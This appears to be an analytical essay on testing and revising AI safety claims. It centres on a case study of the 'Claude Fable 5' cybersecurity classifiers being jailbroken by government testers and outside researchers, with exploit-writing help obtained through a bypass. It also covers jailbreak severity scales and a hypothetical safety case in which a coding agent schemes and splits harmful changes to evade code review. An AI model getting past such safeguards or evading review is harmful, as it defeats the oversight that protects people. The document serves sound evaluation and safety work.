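Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest targets. One of the omitted methods had already got past the classifiers on three earlier Claude models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that cheap, ready-made attacks of this kind rarely work on them, but weak evidence of how they would hold up against a patient attacker. FAR.AI's announcement says that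 finding no universal jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety".

### Checking that the testers could have succeeded

A failed campaign means little if the testers would have failed even against a flawed system. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini argue that how much a passed test should increase trust in a piece of software depends on how likely testing is to reveal its faults.

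A developer can check this by giving the testers a weakened system with a known flaw. Suppose a team finds such flaws 60% of the time. Suppose also that a reviewer starts out 90% sure that a universal jailbreak exists, which is reasonable given that the UK AI Security Institute found one in every system whose safeguards it tested. If the team then fails to break the real system, the reviewer should still be about 78% sure:

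$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1} \approx 0.78$$

If three such teams failed independently, the figure would fall to about 37%. This large drop requires the teams to use different methods and the planted flaws to be as hard to find as the real ones. Planted flaws are usually easier to find, because somebody had to think of them.

### Stopping rules set in advance

A tester who can stop at any time can stop when the results look good. Suppose attacks on a system succeed at exactly the highest rate the developer is willing to accept, and each campaign is just long enough to have a 5% chance of finding no successful attack. A developer that runs ten such campaigns has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish, so readers need to know about all ten to judge that result.

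By the rule of three, a tester needs 150,000 independent attempts without a success to support the claim "fewer than 1 in 50,000 attempts succeed" with 95% confidence. A tester who wants to allow for one success needs about 237,000 attempts and has to decide this before starting. Someone who plans 150,000 attempts, sees one success and then extends the campaign to 237,000 gets two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly accepting a system with a true success rate of 1 in 50,000 from 5% to about 7.6%.

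The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a success. FAR.AI did this by requiring an attack to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. For their cost estimates, Timm and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need 103 requests to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one. To keep the chance that low, the attacker should accept only a jailbreak that works on about 85 of the 103 requests. But the threshold in their model is 75%, so a jailbreak that really works 75% of the time would pass about half the time.

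Claims that no universal jailbreak exists need a different kind of rule, because failed attempts can never prove them. The tester can still fix how hard to look. A plan for an invented chatbot filter might read:

> We are looking for a universal jailbreak of version 4 of the filter, meaning one that gets detailed answers to at least 15 of our 20 questions. Three teams that do not share notes will each work for 400 hours. Each team will first attack a weakened version with a known flaw, and we will report whether it found the flaw. If a team finds a new kind of partial success in its last 100 hours, it will continue for another 100, up to 800 hours in total. We will stop early only if a team finds a universal jailbreak and another team reproduces it. If we change the filter, the hour count restarts. We will publish the result on March 1, 2027, along with the results of all earlier campaigns.

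The 100-hour extension is a simple version of the Good-Turing idea, since a team that is still finding new things has probably not finished. The 800-hour limit keeps the campaign from going on forever. A team that reaches it should say in the published result if it was still making discoveries when the budget ran out.

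## Claude Fable 5, June to December 2026: one claim through successive reviews

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it relied heavily on null results to argue that the safeguards were strong enough. The safeguards mattered because Fable 5 is the same trained model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners. The models' *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to catch requests of this kind and pass them to Opus 4.8.

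### What testers achieved before the launch

The bug bounty had public and private parts. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took around 1,000 hours. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so either most attempts involved little thought or the estimate is too low. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, fairly simple tasks.

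The private part tested Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. If the submissions were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.15% on the success rate. Anthropic acknowledged that participants, unlike real attackers, could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

AISI got further in less time. It attacked the final launch version of the safeguards, and within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long one and was still working on this at launch. AISI warned that these times do not show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because the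 testing window was short and AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single questions, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and found that it complied with none. This doesn't conflict with AISI's result, because AISI developed its own jailbreaks. But Anthropic reported the partner's result in the launch announcement and AISI's success with single questions only in the system card. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, but not that it already had a jailbreak for single questions.

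The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards, and used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It attacked a stand-in for Fable 5, which was Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that on more complex and realistic tasks it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system", which seems to be true only because Trajectory Labs attacked the stand-in. Yet Anthropic counted the public bounty's hours on the stand-in as evidence for Fable 5, so it should count successful attacks on the stand-in as well as failed ones.

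### From the launch to the return of access

Soon after the launch, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also argued that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, and that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

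Anthropic's point about the outputs is good if accurate. Its definition of a jailbreak is less convincing, because it differs from the one Anthropic gave on June 30, which was simply a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including refusal training. By that earlier definition, Pliny may have had a jailbreak, though perhaps a harmless one.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received the government's directive. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that this was the first time the US had used such powers to restrict an AI model. It also reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately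 fix the jailbreak and disable access.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By June 30, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

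Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had found inadequate on June 12.

### The dispute over Amazon's report

The government has said little in public about its reasons. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details, and CNAS reports only that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". Still, there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Three days after the launch, officials learned that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on a model that can write working exploits without those safeguards. They could not yet know how much further the method would go, and AISI's interim results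 gave them another reason for doubt.

The form of the order is harder to defend, because an attacker's nationality has little to do with whether a jailbreak works. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the outcome differently, saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

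In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its later tests on other models supported its claim about the vulnerabilities.

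Those tests show that the researchers gained little from the bypass, but they are weaker evidence about what someone else could have gained. The researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, so the report could not show whether the same method would also help find flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and said that Anthropic was not paying her. She told *The Atlantic* that the episode was just "the model working as intended" for cyber defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). In her own post, which Willison links to, she argued that the export controls harm US cyber defence.

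Moussouris is persuasive about the harm, because defenders need a model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's own account gives less support to the idea that the safeguards held. Anthropic classed the behaviour as a borderline case that is unlikely to be dangerous but that the safeguards block out of caution. On that account, the researchers got past an intended block, even if little harm could have resulted.

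### Anthropic's main sentences

Seven of Anthropic's statements from June 9 and June 12 are specific enough to check against the published evidence.

| Statement | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". | June 9 | True but read too broadly |
| Outside red teams found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far". | June 9 | Survived |
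| The classifiers should "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". | June 9 | Shown false for single questions; not settled for long tasks |
| "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". | June 12 | Unsupported |
| Somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. | June 12 | Survived |
| The safeguards are "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". | June 12 | Supported for Anthropic's own models; unsupported for other companies' |
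| The jailbreaks disclosed to Anthropic were benign or minor. | June 12 | Unsupported |

#### The 1,000 hours

Anthropic's sentence about the bounty is accurate, but it doesn't mention that most of the testing used a stand-in, Opus 4.8. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the company had subjected Fable 5 itself to over 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming, which is a natural way to read the announcement. The hours are relevant evidence because the stand-in used the same classifier, but a separate detector that reads the model's internal activity differed between the two models. Anthropic could have prevented the misreading by adding "mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards".

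#### "No universal jailbreak", with and without the qualifier

Anthropic's June 9 sentence about outside red teams fits AISI's account, since AISI had not reliably completed long tasks and the sentence mentioned AISI's progress. By June 12, Anthropic had dropped the limitation to long tasks and the reference to AISI. It now said that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a way to get past the safeguards "very broadly" and obtain many kinds of hacking help.

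AISI's jailbreak for single questions might meet that definition. It worked in several areas of offensive hacking, but AISI did not publish how many areas or how often it worked. Anthropic had used a stricter definition in the system card, under which a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. A jailbreak that fails on long tasks would probably not qualify. Anthropic may also have had unpublished details from AISI that justified the broader sentence. The published evidence does not support that sentence, but nobody has shown it to be false.

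Quartz (2026) repeated the claim without the qualifier and named AISI among the organisations that had found no universal jailbreak. The reporter can hardly be blamed for the omission, because Anthropic's own statement had left the qualifier out.

#### Several days of attack

The system card predicts, just before it gives AISI's results, that the classifiers would hold up for several days. This is the easiest of Anthropic's seven predictions to test. If "hold up" covers single questions, AISI had already refuted it within a few hours. Anthropic may have meant only that nobody would find a universal jailbreak in that time, since its next sentence discusses what it would do if somebody did. AISI tested for two or three days, which was too short to settle that narrower claim. The prediction would have been much more useful if Anthropic had stated what would count as a failure.

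#### The prediction that somebody will succeed

Anthropic had reason to predict that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. CNAS notes that AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. But the prediction has no date, so no number of failed attacks could refute it, and a successful one would confirm it. It is an honest warning to customers, but not evidence of how long the safeguards will last.

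#### "Substantially more effective"

The comparison with Anthropic's earlier models is well supported. An automated attacker could make up to 400 attempts at steering the model, and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Hall's count of known jailbreaks that worked also fell with each model, from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the suspension cut his testing short.

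Anthropic's sentence, however, covers every model any company had deployed. The outside partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks called Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested, but the system card names only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 among the other models it tested. AISI had explicitly ruled out using its results for comparisons. Anthropic had good evidence for the narrower claim that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of its own previous models.

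#### Benign or minor findings

On June 12, Anthropic described the potential jailbreaks it had received as "either entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos. This seems inconsistent with AISI's report, three days earlier, of a jailbreak that sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic may have meant only disclosures made after the launch, or may have judged that weaker models could take the same steps. It gave neither explanation in the statement.

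### The published list and the severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can better control who has access |
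| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing flaws that somebody has already identified | Allow it, with occasional mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a "safety margin". It considers jailbreaks minor if they get past only these blocks, more serious if they unblock a particular harmful behaviour, and most serious if they unblock a whole class of such behaviours.

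The list also excludes some activities from these classifiers' scope, such as fraud without malware and cheating in games. Getting Fable 5 to write a scam email therefore does not refute a claim about its cybersecurity classifiers.

#### Five levels and four axes

Anthropic also proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. If the score on the first axis, capability gain, is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0.

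CNAS had published a similar proposal on June 26, shortly before Anthropic outlined its own.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what attackers can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work on single questions, conversations or long tasks? | None | Depth |
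| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Anthropic's scale has no axis for depth, which matters for Fable 5 because AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions but only partly on longer tasks. An assessor could record that difference directly on CNAS's scale, but on Anthropic's would have to fold it into the score for capability gain or breadth, where readers could not see it.

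CNAS also proposes that government agencies do the assessing. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the risk. Anthropic's draft is mainly for developers deciding how urgently to respond, although the company hopes governments will use the same terms.

Anthropic's scoring is more credible because the assessor may raise the level set by the sum of the four scores but may not lower it. The assessor might raise it if, for example, a developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. But much of the assessor's discretion is in the first score, which measures capability gain. By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak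 CJS-0. Someone who doubted that comparison would have to dispute the capability gain score.

#### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would behave the same way, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

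Scoring a jailbreak against other available tools is a sensible way to measure the additional harm it causes. It is an awkward basis for a safety claim, because the claim can become easier to satisfy without any improvement in the safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 score as less severe. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify lower severity scores while the total danger grows. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing two scores, one against the tools available at launch and one against those available at the time of assessment.

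### Whether Anthropic clarified the line or moved it

Much of what Anthropic published in July was consistent with what it had said at launch, when it warned that the classifiers would block harmless requests and distinguished universal jailbreaks from narrower ones. The "safety margin" was a new name for a policy that existed on June 9.

The division of dual-use work into high and low risk is a bigger change. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card that the blocks were for potentially harmful offensive uses, including activities that could serve attack or defence. It did not say then that finding flaws other models could find was of little concern. A reviewer using the June documents could reasonably have counted Amazon's result as a failure of the safeguards, but Anthropic's later category makes the same result look minor.

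The result is not fully excusable even under the new list. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify vulnerabilities, which counts as low-risk dual use if other models could find them. In one case they also got code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Exploit development is listed as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. Anthropic could reply that the code only helped to test a repair, which is roughly how Moussouris describes it, and it is unclear from the list which description applies.

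The list should therefore count as a clarification for jailbreaks reported after July and as a change of scope for earlier ones. Researchers can now tell which results Anthropic will treat as serious, and can submit them through a reporting programme it opened on HackerOne. But Anthropic reserved the right to change the categories, so a reviewer should record which version of the list was in force when an attack succeeded.

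### Fable 5.1 and later tests

In July, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with cheap, ready-made attacks and found no universal jailbreak, as it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. On September 1, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, and changed both the safeguards and the claim about them.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June was now an ordinary feature. This fits Anthropic's view that the behaviour had never been very dangerous. It also means that fewer behaviours count as jailbreaks for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, so a lower count of jailbreaks would not by itself show that the safeguards had improved.

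In September, Anthropic said it had found no "evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", whereas in June it had said that nobody had found a universal one. A universal jailbreak, which works on every kind of task, could still fall below "critical", the top level on Anthropic's draft scale, if it took months of specialist work to find and the finder kept it secret. The September statement therefore does not establish whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Severity may well be the better measure for deciding how to respond, but a developer that changes its measure should report both the old and new ones for at least one release.

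*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides outside evidence on both versions. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with automated attacks and added Fable 5.1 some months later. The harmful requests came from ten areas, including fraud, violence and cybersecurity. Each model faced 15,652 attempts of the same two kinds, and an attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

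| Model | Success rate, all areas | Success rate, cybersecurity | Share of attempts that got any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 9.24% | 91.0% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.28% | 56.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 1.17% | 76.4% |

The cybersecurity results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards were much better than those of Opus 4.8. Out of roughly 1,450 attempts on each model, 134 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 4 against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, with 17 successful attacks, but still far better than Opus 4.8.

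Across all areas, Fable 5.1 did worst of the three. Its weakest areas included psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, which its cybersecurity classifiers do not cover. "Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5" is therefore a fair summary of Franco's overall result, but it does not refute Anthropic's claim about hacking.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded at similar rates: 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The unadjusted rates are the relevant ones for judging whether the safeguards prevent harm, because an empty reply does prevent it, though a customer with a legitimate question may consider an empty reply a failure. Counting only answered attempts made little difference for simpler, single-message attacks, which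 succeeded on 0.7% of those attempts on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

Franco points out one serious weakness in the comparison between the two Fable models. A newer AI model generated the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some of the difference may come from a better attacker. Franco doubts that this explains all of it, because a better attacker should have done better everywhere, and Fable 5.1 resisted adaptive attacks on child safety about twice as well as Fable 5 had. Repeating the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show how much of the decline is real, but Franco has not done so.

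## Correcting, narrowing or withdrawing a claim after it breaks

After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had to fix the model, explain the result and define its terms again while customers had no access. A developer will handle this better if it has already decided how to respond to a counterexample.

### When a counterexample arrives

Suppose a developer sells Clerk 3, an AI assistant that answers a company's email. Each customer keeps a register of confidential documents, and a filter compares every outgoing message with the text of those documents. The developer claims, "Clerk 3 cannot send a registered document to anyone outside the company." The developer's testers asked Clerk 3 to send 2,000 registered documents to an outside address, and the filter blocked every one. Then a customer reports that Clerk 3 has emailed a registered contract to a supplier.

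The developer should first prevent further harm, perhaps by switching off attachments. It can then work through six steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. The developer sends the contract again and discovers that the file was a scan. The filter reads text, and a scan is a picture.
2. Compare the failure with the claim as published, not as the staff now remember it. The claim covered every registered document, so the scan is a counterexample. If the contract had not been on the register, the claim would have survived.
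3. Find the premise that failed. The argument assumed that the filter could read every file, but nobody had written that down.
4. Search for other failures of the same kind. Photographs of a page and password-protected files also defeat the filter.
5. Correct, narrow or withdraw the claim. A wrong figure needs correcting. A claim that still holds under useful conditions needs narrowing. If the developer doesn't yet know where the claim holds, it should withdraw it until it does.
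6. Tell everyone who relied on the claim, and tell them what to do. Other customers may have sent scans without noticing, so they should search their old mail.

A failure can disprove a claim even if nobody can repeat it. If the mail logs show that the contract left the company, the claim is false. Popper thought that a single event nobody can repeat has no significance for science, but that standard is too strict here. Language models also vary in their behaviour. If Clerk makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 tries, there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts to repeat it will all fail.

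A written safety case makes these steps faster. UK AISI gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak posted on social media. The team can check whether the safety case already covers the jailbreak, and use that to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

Withdrawing a claim does not undo what people did because they believed it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* illustrates this with RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. If RobotCorp catches the agent scheming, it suspends the agent and pulls all the code the agent contributed since the last verified version. It also has to audit the robots it already shipped, because suspending the agent does not change the code in them.

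### Three ways to revise a claim

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples in "Proofs and Refutations" (1963–64), a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils. They discuss a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher starts the proof by imagining the solid as a hollow rubber skin, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat.

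One pupil shows that a later step of the proof fails for an ordinary cube, although the formula is right for cubes. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, which leaves the conjecture unsupported. Another pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This is a global counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false. The pupils and their teacher then try three ways to save the conjecture.

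#### Redefining the terms

One pupil replies that the hollow cube is a "monster" and not a polyhedron. He redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it, then does the same for each counterexample that follows. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as any solid that fits the formula, which would make the conjecture true by definition and therefore worthless.

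Clerk's developer could reply that a scan is a picture of a document, not a document, or even define a registered document as one that the filter recognises. No future counterexample could then break the claim, but the supplier would still have the contract.

A developer can legitimately adopt a new definition if it announces the change. When the teacher has to repair his own proof, he refuses to say that he had "meant" the corrected version all along. To be equally honest, Anthropic would have to treat its later list of what Fable 5 should block as a new scope when judging jailbreaks reported before the list.

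#### Listing exceptions

A more reasonable pupil accepts the counterexamples and lists them as exceptions, restricting the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher immediately mentions two pyramids joined along an edge, and the pupil has to add a third exception. Lakatos calls this exception-barring, and the teacher objects that nobody can know when the list is complete.

The pupil then limits the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The narrower claim is safer, but it excludes many solids that fit the formula, and the pupil chose it without examining why the proof had failed.

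With an exception added, the claim about Clerk would read "cannot send a registered document to an outsider, except as a scan". A password-protected copy would break that version the following month. A narrower claim, that Clerk doesn't leak documents in plain-text emails, is probably true but of little use to a customer who sends attachments all day.

#### Writing the hidden assumption into the claim

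The teacher goes back to the proof and finds the step that failed, which assumes that you can cut a face out of any solid and stretch the rest flat. You can't do this with the hollow cube, so he limits the formula to solids that can be flattened this way. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation (a lemma is a step that a proof relies on). The one condition excludes the hollow cube, the joined pyramids and other solids that nobody in the class has thought of.

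The same method gives Clerk's developer this claim:

> Clerk 3 does not send a registered document to an outsider in any file whose text the filter can read.

This single condition covers scans, photographs and locked files. The engineers can also see from it that they should build a version that holds any unreadable file until a person approves it.

More hidden assumptions may remain. A pupil puts a small cube on top of a larger one, which satisfies the teacher's condition but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The larger cube's top face is now a ring, and the proof had assumed that cutting any face along a diagonal leaves two pieces. The teacher adds that as a second condition. Clerk might similarly split a long report across four emails to stay under a size limit. The filter can read each email, but none contains enough of the report to match the register. The developer had assumed that a document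 always travels in one message, and must add that to the claim too.

In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil points out that the best exception lists, drawn up after careful study of the proof, come close to the teacher's method. The quality of a revision depends on whether the person making it goes back to the argument for the claim. A developer that never wrote down its argument has no steps to check, so it can only list exceptions.

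Lakatos also described what to do afterwards, in a passage that *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) quotes. Mathematicians should look for the newly found assumption in other proofs and recheck whatever they had concluded from the original conjecture. If Clerk's developer uses the same filter in a chat product, it also needs to revise its claim about that product.

### Whether the new claim can still fail

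Popper considered a change to a theory ad hoc if it made the theory harder to refute. He accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable. If scientists changed a theory's definitions, he wanted them to treat it as a new theory and test it from the beginning.

Applied strictly, this test would rule out every narrowed safety claim, because each condition removes some cases that could have refuted the claim. It is more useful for developers to ask whether the new claim could still be refuted by cases nobody has tested. Adding "except as a scan" creates no such possibility. "Any file whose text the filter can read" does, because it implies that the filter will catch registered documents in readable formats nobody has tried, and a tester could quickly check a sample of those.

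Lakatos later proposed a similar standard for science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a series of theories progressive if each one predicts new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. He also thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades even though Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. A developer has less excuse to wait, since its customers bear the risk in the meantime. It can keep working on the idea behind a refuted claim, but it should stop telling people to rely on the claim.

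RobotCorp's safety case borrowed a premise from DeepMind's argument about scheming, that oversight which works on human employees will also work on an AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* withdraws the premise because no measurement bears on it, and says that "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". The replacement claim is that code review will stop some minimum share of the harmful changes that testers plant, against an adversary whose abilities the case describes. Testing could prove this claim false, which is an improvement, but the minimum has no number yet and RobotCorp still has to gather the evidence.

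The revision also marks four doubts as "cancelled" because they were objections to the premise it dropped. One was that the agent could spread a harmful change over several harmless-looking ones. The agent could still do that, and the case now relies on a new check for it that has no established precedent. Dropping a premise removes the doubts about it but not the dangers that prompted them, so reviewers should look at what happened to each danger as well as each doubt. The same paper suggests asking whether a case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary".

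### Wording that stays true

Many claims fail because they use a common phrase that is too strong for the evidence. The figures in this table are invented, except for the survey result.

| Phrase that tends to fail | Version that stays true | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust to prompt injection" | "Blocked 490 of 500 published attacks, none of them adapted to this filter" | Somebody may design an attack for this filter. |
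| "The model cannot write working exploits" | "Two testers spent six weeks trying and did not get a working exploit" | Better prompts or tools may bring out an ability that the testers missed. |
| "No participant believed the model met the threshold" | "After follow-up, 15 of 16 put the chance below 50%, and one did not answer directly" | A missing answer is not a "no". |
| "The issue is resolved" | "Version 2.3 blocked the reported attack in 200 of 200 tries and 11 of 12 variants" | The repair may cover only the reported example. |
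| "All known jailbreaks are fixed" | "On May 1, version 4 blocked 38 of the 40 jailbreaks reported to us" | Other people may know of jailbreaks that the developer doesn't. |
| "No evidence of misuse" | "Staff read the 300 most suspicious of 2 million chats and found no misuse" | The short phrase would be just as true if nobody had looked. |
| "Independently verified" | "An outside team repeated our tests but did not assess whether they resemble real use" | Readers assume that the outsiders checked everything. |
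| "The safest model available" | "On May 1, it complied with fewer of our 300 harmful requests than models A and B did" | The developer didn't test every model, and rivals release new ones. |
| "Safe for general use" | "We judged the risks listed below acceptable for a hosted service" | "Safe" sets no threshold, so people cannot agree on what would refute it. |

Nearly all of the longer versions report what someone did on a particular occasion, so new findings may make them less relevant but will rarely make them false.

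A developer can write most reports of a failed search in one pattern: as of date D, team T, with access A and effort E, found no failure F in version V; known gaps are G. For Clerk, it might read:

> Three outside testers had the filter's source code and a combined 120 hours. As of April 5, 2027, they had found no case in which Clerk 3.1 sent a whole registered document to an outsider in one message without a person's approval. The known gaps are documents split across several messages, and summaries in Clerk's own words, which nobody tested.

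The list of gaps is the part a marketing department will most want to cut. If the developer leaves it out, readers will assume there are no gaps. The pattern also describes only a search, so the developer still has to argue that the search was good enough for the decision it wants to make.

### Keeping a claim current

"Closed" is a poor label for a problem because it could mean that the developer fixed it, decided to live with it or stopped looking. Four other labels are more informative:

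- Open means that nobody has dealt with the problem yet.
- Mitigated means that a named measure has reduced the risk, and the entry describes what remains.
- Accepted means that a named person has agreed to tolerate the risk until a stated date.
- Superseded means that a newer entry or claim has replaced this one, which stays on file.

Gohar and colleagues use a similar set of labels on their Defeater Cards: open, mitigated and residual. The label matters less than the date and explanation beside it. Clerk's developer could keep a public log like this one:

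| Date | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2027 | Clerk 3.0 sent a scanned contract to a supplier. We withdrew our claim and told all customers. | Open |
| February 9 | We published a new claim, limited to files whose text the filter can read. | Open |
| February 23 | Clerk 3.1 holds unreadable files until a person approves them. People may still approve one by mistake. | Mitigated |
| March 16 | Clerk 3.1 split a registered report across four emails. We limited the claim to documents sent in one message. | Open |
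| March 30 | Our head of security accepted the risk from split documents until June 30, when we expect to release a fix. | Accepted |

The log keeps the old entries, so a customer who bought Clerk in January can see which claim applied then. RobotCorp's safety case also keeps its withdrawn premise, labeled "Withdrawn", as an audit trail.

#### Expiry dates and triggers

RobotCorp's main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from the coding agent is below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The company's claim about code review applies to a particular model version, the software around it and the permissions the agent has. If any of these changes, RobotCorp has to repeat its tests, and until the agent passes them it may propose code but not add it to the product. This is a good rule because the agent stays restricted even if everybody forgets to run the tests.

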